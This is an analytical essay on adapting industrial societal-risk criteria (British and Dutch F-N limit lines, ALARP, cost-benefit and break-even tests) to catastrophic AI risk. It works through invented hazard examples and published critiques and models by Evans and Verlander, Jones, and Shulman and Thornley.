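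HSE's accounts of the Canvey decision also differ. An appendix to the 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) describes how a government committee on dangerous substances used the second Canvey report to set limits for ports, roads and railways. It gives the same frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, but for 500 deaths instead of 50. With a slope of −1, the resulting line is 0.1/n, ten times looser than the line from the 2001 document. A proposal to apply the Canvey limit to AI therefore needs to specify which version it uses.

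### The Dutch line

For an individual hazardous facility, TU Delft gives the Dutch line as

C(n) = 0.001/n²

At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British limit of 1 in 5,000. Dividing the British formula by the Dutch one gives 10n, where n is the number of deaths, so the Dutch limit is ten times stricter at one death and 10,000 times stricter at a thousand. For the largest disasters, almost all of the difference comes from the Dutch line's steeper slope.

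The Dutch line is nominally strict but has never been an absolute prohibition. LPVL describes it as an orientation value, whereas the Dutch limit on individual risk is a legal norm. An authority has to justify permitting a facility above the line and, according to TU Delft, also has to justify accepting the risk from a facility below it.

LPVL reports that an evaluation of Dutch policy found that F-N curves did not fit the way administrators and citizens think about risk. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet written before the new Environment and Planning Act took effect, explains that the Act no longer prescribes the calculation. Officials instead map the areas where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, and may ask the operator to calculate it. At least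 one province, Zuid-Holland, planned to write the orientation value into its policy rules under the new Act.

### Extending a line to a million deaths

HSE describes its criteria as "directly applicable only to risks from major industrial installations" and warns that they may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model that could help somebody start an epidemic is even less like an industrial installation than a dam or a stadium is. A regulator could still put n = 1,000,000 into the formula, and the British line would then give a limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

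That figure depends on the slope, and there is no evidence from Canvey for choosing −1, since a slope of −2 fits the ministers' decision equally well. If the regulator keeps the anchor at 50 deaths but changes the slope from −1 to −2, L becomes 0.5 and the limit at a million deaths falls to 1 in 2 trillion a year. This is 20,000 times stricter because a million deaths is 20,000 times the anchor.

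A regulator who extends the line also assumes that people would accept AI risks on roughly the same terms as ministers accepted the risk at Canvey. Dutch engineers account for such terms explicitly with a policy factor, which is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from. In TU Delft's worked example for flood protection, this factor and the smaller number of sites produce a line of 0.11/n², about 110 times looser than the Dutch line for chemical plants. It is unclear what factor would suit AI, because many people benefit from it, but an epidemic would also kill people who had never used it and had no say in its release.

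It is also hard to show that any system complies. At a million deaths, the Dutch line allows one event in a quadrillion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe, and no assessor could support such an estimate with evidence. A regulator who applied this limit honestly would have to forbid any system that could conceivably contribute to a million deaths, and a company that claimed to meet it would be making the number up. It might be more honest for the regulator to apply the line only up to a cut-off, say 10,000 deaths, and use another rule for larger disasters.

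### Checking hazards A, B and C

A system passes if its frequency F(n) divided by the limit C(n) is at most 1 for every number of deaths n. If the frequency curve is shaped like a staircase, the ratio only needs to be checked at the end of each flat step, where it is highest because the limit falls along the step while the frequency stays the same.

The table checks each of the three invented hazards as a separate system, using the example's two invented lines.

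| Hazard (invented) | Frequency per year | Limit on neutral line, 10/n | Ratio | Limit on steep line, 100/n² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 deaths | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B, 1,000 deaths | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| C, 1,000,000 deaths | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 10,000 |

All three hazards pass the neutral line. On the steep line, A passes, but B is ten times over the limit and C is 10,000 times over. The two lines cross at ten deaths, below which the steep line is the looser one. Whether B and C may continue therefore depends on the slope. The slope also reverses the order of the hazards, since A is the closest of the three to exceeding the neutral limit but the only one within the steep limit.

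These lines are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and the neutral line is a thousand times looser than the British one. All three hazards exceed the British line, A by a factor of 500 and B and C by a factor of 100. A chemical works that killed five people every year would soon be shut down.

The slope also affects which safeguards help. A developer could bring C within the steep line by making the event 10,000 times rarer. Cutting the death toll only a hundredfold, from a million to 10,000, would also be enough, because the line depends on the square of the number of deaths. Under the neutral line, measures that limit the size of a disaster, such as faster detection of an epidemic, have no such advantage.

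### Why the worst ratio can mislead

Each hazard in the table can kill only a fixed number of people. Real systems can have both small and large accidents, and for such systems the test has a serious flaw. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument step by step. They define a system's intolerability, v, as its highest ratio of frequency to limit:

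v = max over n of F(n)/C(n) = max over n of F(n) × n^α / L

A system is tolerable if v is 1 or less. Someone choosing between systems by this measure would pick the one with the lowest v. This is a minimax rule, which compares options only by their worst features and picks the one whose worst feature is least bad.

A hypothetical comparison shows what can go wrong. Suppose the limit line is 1/n. The first system's curve runs exactly along the line up to 1,000 deaths and then drops to zero. It averages one fatal accident a year. Half of these kill one person, and one in a thousand kills 1,000 people. The second system's accidents always kill 1,000 people and happen 0.0015 times a year, or about once in 670 years.

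The regulator permits the mixed system because its ratio is exactly 1 at every point up to 1,000 deaths. It forbids the second system because that system's ratio is 1.5 at 1,000 deaths, where the limit is 0.001 a year. Yet the mixed system is expected to cause about five times as many deaths. Adding up its F(n) gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 expected deaths a year, compared with 1.5 for the second system.

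Thousand-death accidents cause one expected death a year in the mixed system and 1.5 in the second. The mixed system also causes 6.5 expected deaths a year in smaller accidents. The test does not count these because the mixed system reaches the limit at every accident size but never exceeds it, and a curve that touches the limit line everywhere gets the same score as one that touches it once. Høj makes the same comparison using the line 0.01/n, where two systems that only just meet the limit cause 0.01 and 0.075 expected deaths a year.

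A proper fear of large disasters is a weak defence of the verdict, because a line with α = 1 is supposed to be neutral about size. Even a regulator who weighted each accident by the square of its death toll would find the mixed system worse, with a score of about 1,990 against 1,500. The scores are roughly equal only if the weight rises with the cube of the deaths.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. To calculate it, the decision-maker rates how bad an accident with n deaths is, multiplies that rating by the frequency of such accidents, and adds up the results for all values of n. If every death counts equally, the total is the expected number of deaths.

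### Two systems at the limit

Evans and Verlander regard inconsistency as the more serious objection. If a regulator judges two systems tolerable separately, it should also judge them tolerable when they are described as one system. Likewise, two intolerable systems should remain intolerable together, and two systems exactly at the limit should together be exactly at the limit. This requires the limit for the combined system to be the sum of the two separate limits.

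Evans and Høj give an example that violates the last of these conditions. Both systems have the limit line 1/n. One has an accident with 10 deaths 0.1 times a year, and the other has an accident with 100 deaths 0.01 times a year. Each is exactly at its limit, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. The combined system has the limit line 2/n. It has 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, so its ratio at 10 deaths is 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.5. The combined system therefore scores 0.55 and appears to be well within its limit, although neither accident has become less likely.

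This happens because the two systems reach their limits at different death tolls. At ten deaths, the combined system's limit includes the second system's allowance for ten-death accidents, but the second system uses only a tenth of that allowance. This doesn't happen with expected deaths, because one a year plus one a year is two a year, which equals the combined limit of two.

By the same arithmetic, two systems that fail separately can pass together. If both accidents in the example become 50% more frequent, each system scores 1.5 and fails, but together they score 0.825 and pass. If the limits are added, two systems that pass separately always pass together. If the regulator instead holds the combined system to the original line, 1/n, the two just-tolerable systems together score 1.1 and fail. The verdict therefore depends on how the regulator draws the boundaries of a system and whether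 each system gets its own allowance.

### What counts as one AI system

For a chemical works the boundary is fairly clear. HSE applies its limit to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. The choice of boundary can still look arbitrary for transport routes and pipelines. According to LPVL, Dutch analysts calculated their societal risk per kilometre, so a longer route could carry more total risk without breaching the guideline.

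A regulator could apply the limit to an AI model, a company or the whole industry, and the same risks can pass at one level and fail at another. Suppose that hazard B is the risk from a single model, and that twenty companies each release a similar model whose risks add up. On the neutral line, each model is at a tenth of its limit. Together, the models would cause a thousand-death disaster 0.02 times a year, which is twice the limit if the line applies to the industry. If each model has its own line, the twenty limits add up to 200/n, and the regulator would be tolerating a thousand-death disaster every five years on average.

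A company could exploit this by choosing how its models are grouped for assessment. On the steep line, hazard B is at ten times its limit. If the company divided the model into ten specialised services, each responsible for a tenth of the risk, and persuaded the regulator to assess them separately, each would be exactly at the limit, although the total risk would be the same. A company with two failing models could instead ask for a single assessment of both, as in the example where two scores of 1.5 became 0.825. This only works if the models' worst accidents differ in size, as they would if one model helped with small cyberattacks and the other could help with a large biological attack.

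A company cannot make a system look safer on an F-N curve by listing its accidents as many separate scenarios, because the curve adds their frequencies together. Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, which TU Delft warns generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events. However, an F-N curve can only add up events that fall inside the boundary.

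If an attacker can choose between ten equally capable models, withdrawing one hardly reduces the chance of an attack. Each company could then truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, even if the industry as a whole still produced hazard B in full. Many AI developers measure risk this way. Ziosi and colleagues define this marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and warn that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

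*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that catastrophic risk depends on "the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". Google DeepMind likewise says that its framework will reduce risks to society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. These statements support a limit on the industry's total risk, but no company could apply one alone, because it would need its competitors' risk estimates.

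British regulators have faced a version of this problem with hazardous sites. By 1992, HSE had spent 15 years assessing proposals to build near such sites and had examined more than 5,000 in detail. It observed that each development would add very little to national risk, but that together they would eventually add a significant amount if nobody controlled them. The committee on dangerous substances tried to set a national level for ports by multiplying the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled in Britain. It could not decide whether risk above that level was intolerable, so it called the result a "scrutiny level", at which the risk would merit special study.

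A limit that scales with activity permits more disasters as an industry grows, which is a drawback when growth is fast. If the tonnage doubles, so does the national level. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours likewise permits more crashes a year as people fly more. An AI limit per user or per million queries would let the expected number of disasters grow with the industry, even if the public wanted a fixed ceiling.

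### Using the line as a screen

One reply to Evans and Verlander is that regulators can use a limit line to pick out systems that deserve a closer look, rather than to choose between systems. HSE admits that the method has drawbacks but has found it "a helpful tool if used sensibly". Koessler and colleagues take a similar view of risk thresholds for AI. They list F-N diagrams among the ways to express a threshold, and recommend that thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests on the model, before going ahead.

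In British practice, calling a risk "intolerable" did not always lead to enforcement. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance, its policy was not to enforce reductions where only the societal risk was high. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily in the short term, and larger ones when they replaced old plant. That may be reasonable for a chemical works that lasts several decades. A developer that replaces an AI model within months can change the design sooner, but the model can also reach millions of users before anyone has finished examining its risks more closely.

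If the line is used as a screen, the regulator doesn't have to prefer the mixed system with 7.5 expected deaths to the one with 1.5. The regulator would examine the system with 1.5, see that it has fewer expected deaths, and might allow it. But the mixed system would still pass the screen, so nobody would examine it. The Dutch requirement to justify risks below the line as well as above it partly fixes this. A company can also get past a screen as easily as a firm limit by splitting its model into ten services.

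### Sharing out a risk budget

Splitting no longer gives an advantage if the regulator sets one limit for the whole industry and divides it among the systems. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) takes the first step by defining risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It notes that in aviation the regulator, not the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. *CENTRY* (2026) applies a risk budget within a single AI system. The organisation sets a maximum risk for each of the data, the hardware and the model, adds these up to get the total budget, and keeps updating its estimate of how much each part is using.

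The Dutch line shows how to divide a national budget. TU Delft describes a proposal by the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, which limits the expected number of deaths in the whole country, E, plus a multiple k of the standard deviation, σ:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here β is the policy factor for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation for all of them together is about n√(Mp), and for rare accidents E is small enough to ignore. Solving for p gives a limit for each site:

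p ≤ (100β / (k√M))² / n²

With k = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, the limit for each site is 0.001/n², the same as the Dutch line for chemical installations. The line has a slope of −2 because the committee limited the standard deviation, which is proportional to the number of deaths but only to the square root of the probability. Each site's limit is a thousandth of the national line, 1/n², and would have to be halved if the number of sites doubled.

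Applying the formula to AI would require a regulator to know how many systems there are and to tighten every company's limit when a new competitor arrived. It would also require the systems to fail independently, which seems unlikely. Many products run on the same few models, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others. If all 1,000 sites failed whenever any one did, the standard deviation would be 1,000n√p, and the limit for each site would have to be a thousand times stricter, at 0.000001/n².

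A divided budget can also be stricter than the regulator intended. In Evans and Høj's example, two systems that each use their full share of a national line of 2/n together reach only 55% of it. Neither operator may add any risk at the death toll where its own system is at the limit, even though the national total is below the line. This errs on the side of safety, but it may needlessly exclude a useful product. The regulator could let companies trade parts of their allowances, but somebody would have to check the total after every trade.

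### Limiting expected deaths as well

In the withdrawn British guidance, HSE instead told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because recent research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. It took the point at 50 deaths, assumed a line through it with a slope of −1, and converted that line into a single boundary of 75,000.

The guidance gives no unit for this figure, but it makes sense as millionths of a death per year, which comes to 0.075 deaths a year. Adding up 0.01/n for every n from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives the same number, so HSE seems to have imagined a site whose curve runs along the limit line and stops at about 1,000 deaths. The lower boundary was 520 in the same unit, and HSE regarded risks below it as broadly acceptable. That figure fits a line a hundred times lower than the limit line that stops at about 100 deaths.

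The conversion therefore depends on the cut-off. If the British line continues to a million deaths, the sum rises from 0.075 to about 0.14 deaths a year. With no cut-off, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly. The Dutch line adds up to less than 0.0017 deaths a year however far it extends. A regulator who wants to convert a neutral line for AI into a cap on expected deaths must first choose the largest disaster to include.

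A cap on expected deaths would exclude the mixed system that the line allowed. If the regulator applied the cap to the total, it would also remove the benefit of splitting or pooling, because expected deaths from separate systems add up. Anterola and colleagues use a similar measure to compare AI companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Following the method of Murray and colleagues, they estimate the harm from each route of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit, so a regulator may have no reliable total to cap for some of the worst hazards.

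A regulator who used only expected deaths would also lose the ability to set limits by the size of a disaster, which is the purpose of a limit line. Hazards B and C each cause one expected death a year, so any cap on expected deaths that allows one also allows the other. The neutral line does not separate them either, since both are at a tenth of its limit. To treat a million deaths at once as worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each, the regulator needs a line with a slope steeper than −1.

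## Weighing a safeguard's cost against the deaths it prevents

To apply a cost-benefit test to a safeguard, an analyst needs to know what the safeguard would change and what it would cost. The rule is to fund the safeguard if

V × ΔE + O > K

Here ΔE is the yearly fall in expected deaths, V is the value of a statistical life, O is the yearly value of any other benefits, such as less property damage, and K is the yearly cost. The left-hand side divided by K is the benefit-cost ratio, which must be above 1.

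Suppose hazards A, B and C each have one available safeguard. The table uses a value of $10 million per life, a round figure below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, and leaves out other benefits.

| Safeguard (invented) | Cut in frequency | Expected deaths prevented per year | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | 50% | 2.5 | $25 million | $10 million | 2.5 |
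| Against B | 90% | 0.9 | $9 million | $20 million | 0.45 |
| Against C | 90% | 0.9 | $9 million | $5 million | 1.8 |

A regulator who followed this test would fund A's safeguard first and C's second, and would reject B's. B's and C's safeguards prevent the same number of expected deaths, so C's ranks higher only because it costs a quarter as much. The size of the disaster makes no difference unless the regulator gives extra weight to deaths that happen all at once.

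A regulator who dislikes pricing lives could rank the safeguards by their cost per expected death prevented, which is $4 million for A's, $5.6 million for C's and $22 million for B's. The regulator would need a price only to decide how far down the ranking to go. At the Department of Transportation's value of a life, B's safeguard still fails, with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.64.

If only deaths are counted, B's safeguard costs $11 million a year more than its benefits are worth. It prevents 0.0009 disasters a year, so it would break even if each disaster also did about $12 billion of damage. The disaster in hazard B's fault tree was a blackout long enough to kill a thousand people, which could easily do that much damage. In that case, an analyst who counted only deaths would reject a safeguard worth having.

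Testing B's safeguard only as a whole may also reject a part that is worth buying. If $4 million of the $20 million pays for a measure that halves the frequency by itself, that measure prevents 0.5 expected deaths a year, worth $5 million, and passes the test. The rest of the safeguard costs $16 million and prevents only another 0.4 expected deaths a year, worth $4 million, so it fails.

### Gross disproportion

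British safety law gives a safeguard's benefit more weight than its cost, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test counts a dollar of each equally. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board had to show that supporting the roadway was not "reasonably practicable", a phrase Lord Justice Asquith held to be narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it before any accident happens, and may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

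This is the origin of the ALARP rule. Analysts express the tilt as a disproportion factor, D, and let an operator refuse a safeguard only if

K > D × (V × ΔE + O)

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary test. With a factor of 3, the operator must adopt B's safeguard, because its cost is only 2.2 times its benefit. The operator could refuse it only if it cost more than $27 million a year.

HSE has no formula for the factor. At the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high, so that the bias towards safety grows with the risk.

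It is unclear how this would apply to hazard B. If 50 million people share the risk equally, the risk to each is very low, and a factor of 2 would let the operator refuse the safeguard because twice the benefit is only $18 million. But B is ten times over the steep limit line, and a regulator who took that line seriously would want a much higher factor. Before applying ALARP to AI, a regulator would have to decide whether the factor should rise with the risk to each person or with the risk to society.

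One objection is that a high factor wastes money that could save more lives elsewhere. B's safeguard costs $20 million and prevents 0.9 expected deaths a year, while measures as cheap as A's would prevent five for the same sum. This objection is strong when a government pays for everything from a single safety budget, but weaker when a company pays, because a company that doesn't spend the money on B is unlikely to spend it on preventing A.

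HSE's guidance also leaves the operator's ability to afford the safeguard out of the calculation. A small AI start-up and the richest laboratory would therefore face the same calculation for the same risk. This seems right, because the danger to people is no lower when the company is poor.

### How likely a disaster has to be

C's ratio of 1.8 depends on a frequency that nobody can measure. An analyst can instead turn the calculation round and find how frequent the disaster would have to be for the safeguard to pay. This is called break-even analysis. If a safeguard removes a fraction r of the risk of an event that kills N people, and has no other benefits, the break-even frequency is

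f* = K / (V × N × r)

For C's safeguard, the break-even frequency is $5 million divided by ($10 million × 1,000,000 × 0.9), or about 5.6 in 10 million a year. The safeguard is worth funding for anyone who thinks the disaster happens more often than once in 1.8 million years. For B's safeguard, the break-even frequency is about 1 in 450 a year, more than twice the estimated frequency of 1 in 1,000.

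The advantage is that people who disagree about the frequency may still agree about the safeguard. If one expert put hazard C at 1 in 100,000 a year and another at 1 in a million, both would buy the safeguard, but an expert who put it at 1 in 10 million would not. C is a fairly close case, because the estimate is less than twice the break-even figure and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

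Break-even analysis also requires an estimate of the safeguard's effectiveness. For AI this may be as hard to estimate as the frequency, because nobody can test a safeguard on a disaster that has never happened. If C's safeguard cut the risk by 10% instead of 90%, the disaster would have to happen five times in a million years, five times as often as estimated, for the safeguard to be worth its cost. It is more honest to combine the two unknowns and say that C's safeguard is worth its cost if it prevents at least one disaster in two million years.

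Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American policy research institute, applied this reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). According to RAND's topic page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, the report explores what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger built their scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) puts the costs at anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more, and places all of these incidents well below a national catastrophe.

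Jackson expects such incidents to be common, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and which leave little room to correct errors. If Jackson is right, break-even analysis would work much better for these incidents than for hazard C. A hypothetical programme that costs $200 million a year and prevents a fifth of all incidents costing $1 billion each would pay for itself if more than one such incident a year would otherwise occur. A few years of records would show whether incidents were that frequent.

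In March 2026, a second RAND study applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in research to make AI more trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, the study examined whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The method suits a research programme because nobody can give a firm value for r before knowing what the research will find.

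### The best amount to spend against extinction

A break-even calculation tests whether a proposal is worth its fixed price. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to find the best amount to spend. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses that Jones, a Stanford economist, went on leave to work at Anthropic after doing the research.

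Jones compares the risk from AI to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right response to Covid.

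In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × W

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, W is the satisfaction from the rest of life if disaster does not happen, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar would reduce present satisfaction by as much as it raised expected satisfaction from future life.

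The risk falls as spending rises, but with diminishing returns and never below a floor:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of the removable risk. In the baseline case, which counts only people alive today, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

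In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation also counts one future generation as large as the present one.

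Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between, so the best choice in the model was nearly always either a very large programme or none. When Jones raised the upper limit on initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

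Zero is the best answer when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. As an approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × (value of the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

In the baseline case, the removable risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left-hand side would be 0.3 and the optimal spending would be zero. Optimal spending would also be zero if either the removable share of the risk or the effect of spending on it were five times smaller. It was zero in a third of the simulations because Jones's ranges include many cases where the risk is small and hard to reduce.

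### A problem with the 15.8%

The baseline result fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. People would pay at most 0.6 years of GDP, in total, to eliminate all the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year, the American average that Jones uses, would give up nearly $90,000 over the decade to lower their chance of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

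The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The formula uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending to calculate what people give up. Counting all ten years in both places makes the cost of the first dollar ten times larger relative to its benefit. With Jones's other baseline values, the best level of spending is then zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4%, instead of about 0.24%.

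The simpler argument still holds as an upper bound, since $100,000 is what people would pay if the money removed the whole risk. How close to that bound a government should go depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, and Jones has no data on that. The assumption that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which could go to the most promising projects. If those dollars were two and a half times as effective as the formula assumes, some spending would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk. The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and people who accept those estimates have reason to spend even without the extra effectiveness.

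Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful". That may well be true, but showing it with the model would require better evidence about what safety spending achieves.

### Prices for small risks and very large losses

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks. They observe how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, or what buyers pay for airbags and smoke alarms, and typically ask what people would pay to avoid a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the answer is $1,000. At the same rate, people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk and $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, but most people don't have $1 million. Because people can't pay more than they have, the amount they will pay per unit of risk has to fall as the risk grows.

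Jones allows for this in two ways. The $10 million reflects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so comparing it with a single year's income is less unreasonable than it looks. In the model, giving up each further dollar also reduces welfare more as consumption shrinks. A government that only multiplied expected deaths by $10 million would make neither allowance, and its error would be largest for the hazards with the highest death tolls and probabilities.

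Hazard C does not raise this difficulty. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, about a third of American GDP, but nobody has to pay that to prevent them. If 50 million people share the risk, C's safeguard costs each of them 10 cents a year and gives a benefit worth 18 cents. The 18 cents is doubtful, though, because it is extrapolated from risks thousands of times larger, and it is hard to believe that anyone has a settled opinion about what a 1 in 50 million risk is worth.

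The result also depends on whose deaths the regulator counts. If a disaster from C killed a million people spread evenly across the world, only about 4% of them would be American. A US regulator who counted only those deaths would get a ratio of about 0.07 instead of 1.8 and reject the safeguard. Every other country acting alone would also reject it, even though its benefits would exceed its cost for the world as a whole if all countries used the same value of life.

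### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for spending on prevention without relying on the far future. Longtermists, who especially want humanity's long-term future to go well, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument makes the expected losses almost limitless, so a government that acted on it would impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would not accept that, but they would accept an ordinary cost-benefit test, which Shulman and Thornley think already justifies much more spending than today's.

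Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They derive a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 5% for nuclear war, 3% for pandemics and 10% for AI. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

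They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, which they think would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people kills at least 5/9 of Americans, so the cut reduces each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
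3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6. About 80% of the life-years it saves would go to Americans already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which is enough for the package to pass. Shulman and Thornley regard these inputs as deliberately cautious. With their best estimate of a 0.5-point cut in risk, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

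The case for the package depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This states their judgement clearly but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a cut of 0.062 points, so it passes only if the 0.1 figure is not much too high. On their less cautious inputs, it would pass even if the figure were far too high. In Jones's baseline formula, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for all three dangers combined.

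The package is also mostly about biology. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise. On the same cautious inputs, that $10 billion alone would be worth spending if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, which is a much lower bar. Competent AI safety work on that budget seems likely to clear it, though someone who puts the whole risk from AI at 1 in a million would disagree.

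Unlike AI safeguards, measures against pandemics can be justified by the cost of a past disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. A sceptic can therefore support them without accepting any forecast about five billion deaths.

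Discounting has a large effect in these calculations because the costs come first and the benefits later. At 7% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value, and one a century away keeps about a thousandth. At 2%, a benefit a century away keeps about a seventh. A regulator who used the higher rate would find it hard to justify any safeguard against a distant disaster. Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this problem by looking only one decade ahead.

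For hazard C, the discount rate makes no difference if the safeguard costs $5 million and gives $9 million of benefit every year. It does matter if the company has to pay at the start. Suppose the safeguard costs $70 million once and works for ten years. Its benefits are worth $77 million at a discount rate of 3% and $63 million at 7%, so it passes only at the lower rate. With AI, the safeguard's useful life may matter more than the discount rate. If new models make it obsolete after three years, its benefits come to less than $27 million and it fails whatever the discount rate.

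### The cost of slower AI

The costs counted so far are for research, staff or equipment. Many AI safeguards also delay a model, restrict what it can do or take up computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and these losses should be counted as costs too. If C's safeguard delayed each year's new model by a month, and a month's use was worth $5 million to customers, its total cost would rise from $5 million to $10 million a year, and its ratio would fall from 1.8 to 0.9.

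The losses from a safeguard may include deaths. C's safeguard prevents 0.9 expected deaths a year, so a delay that caused one death a year, perhaps by holding back a better diagnostic tool, would outweigh its benefit. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point against extreme caution, which could deprive living people of cures for disease.

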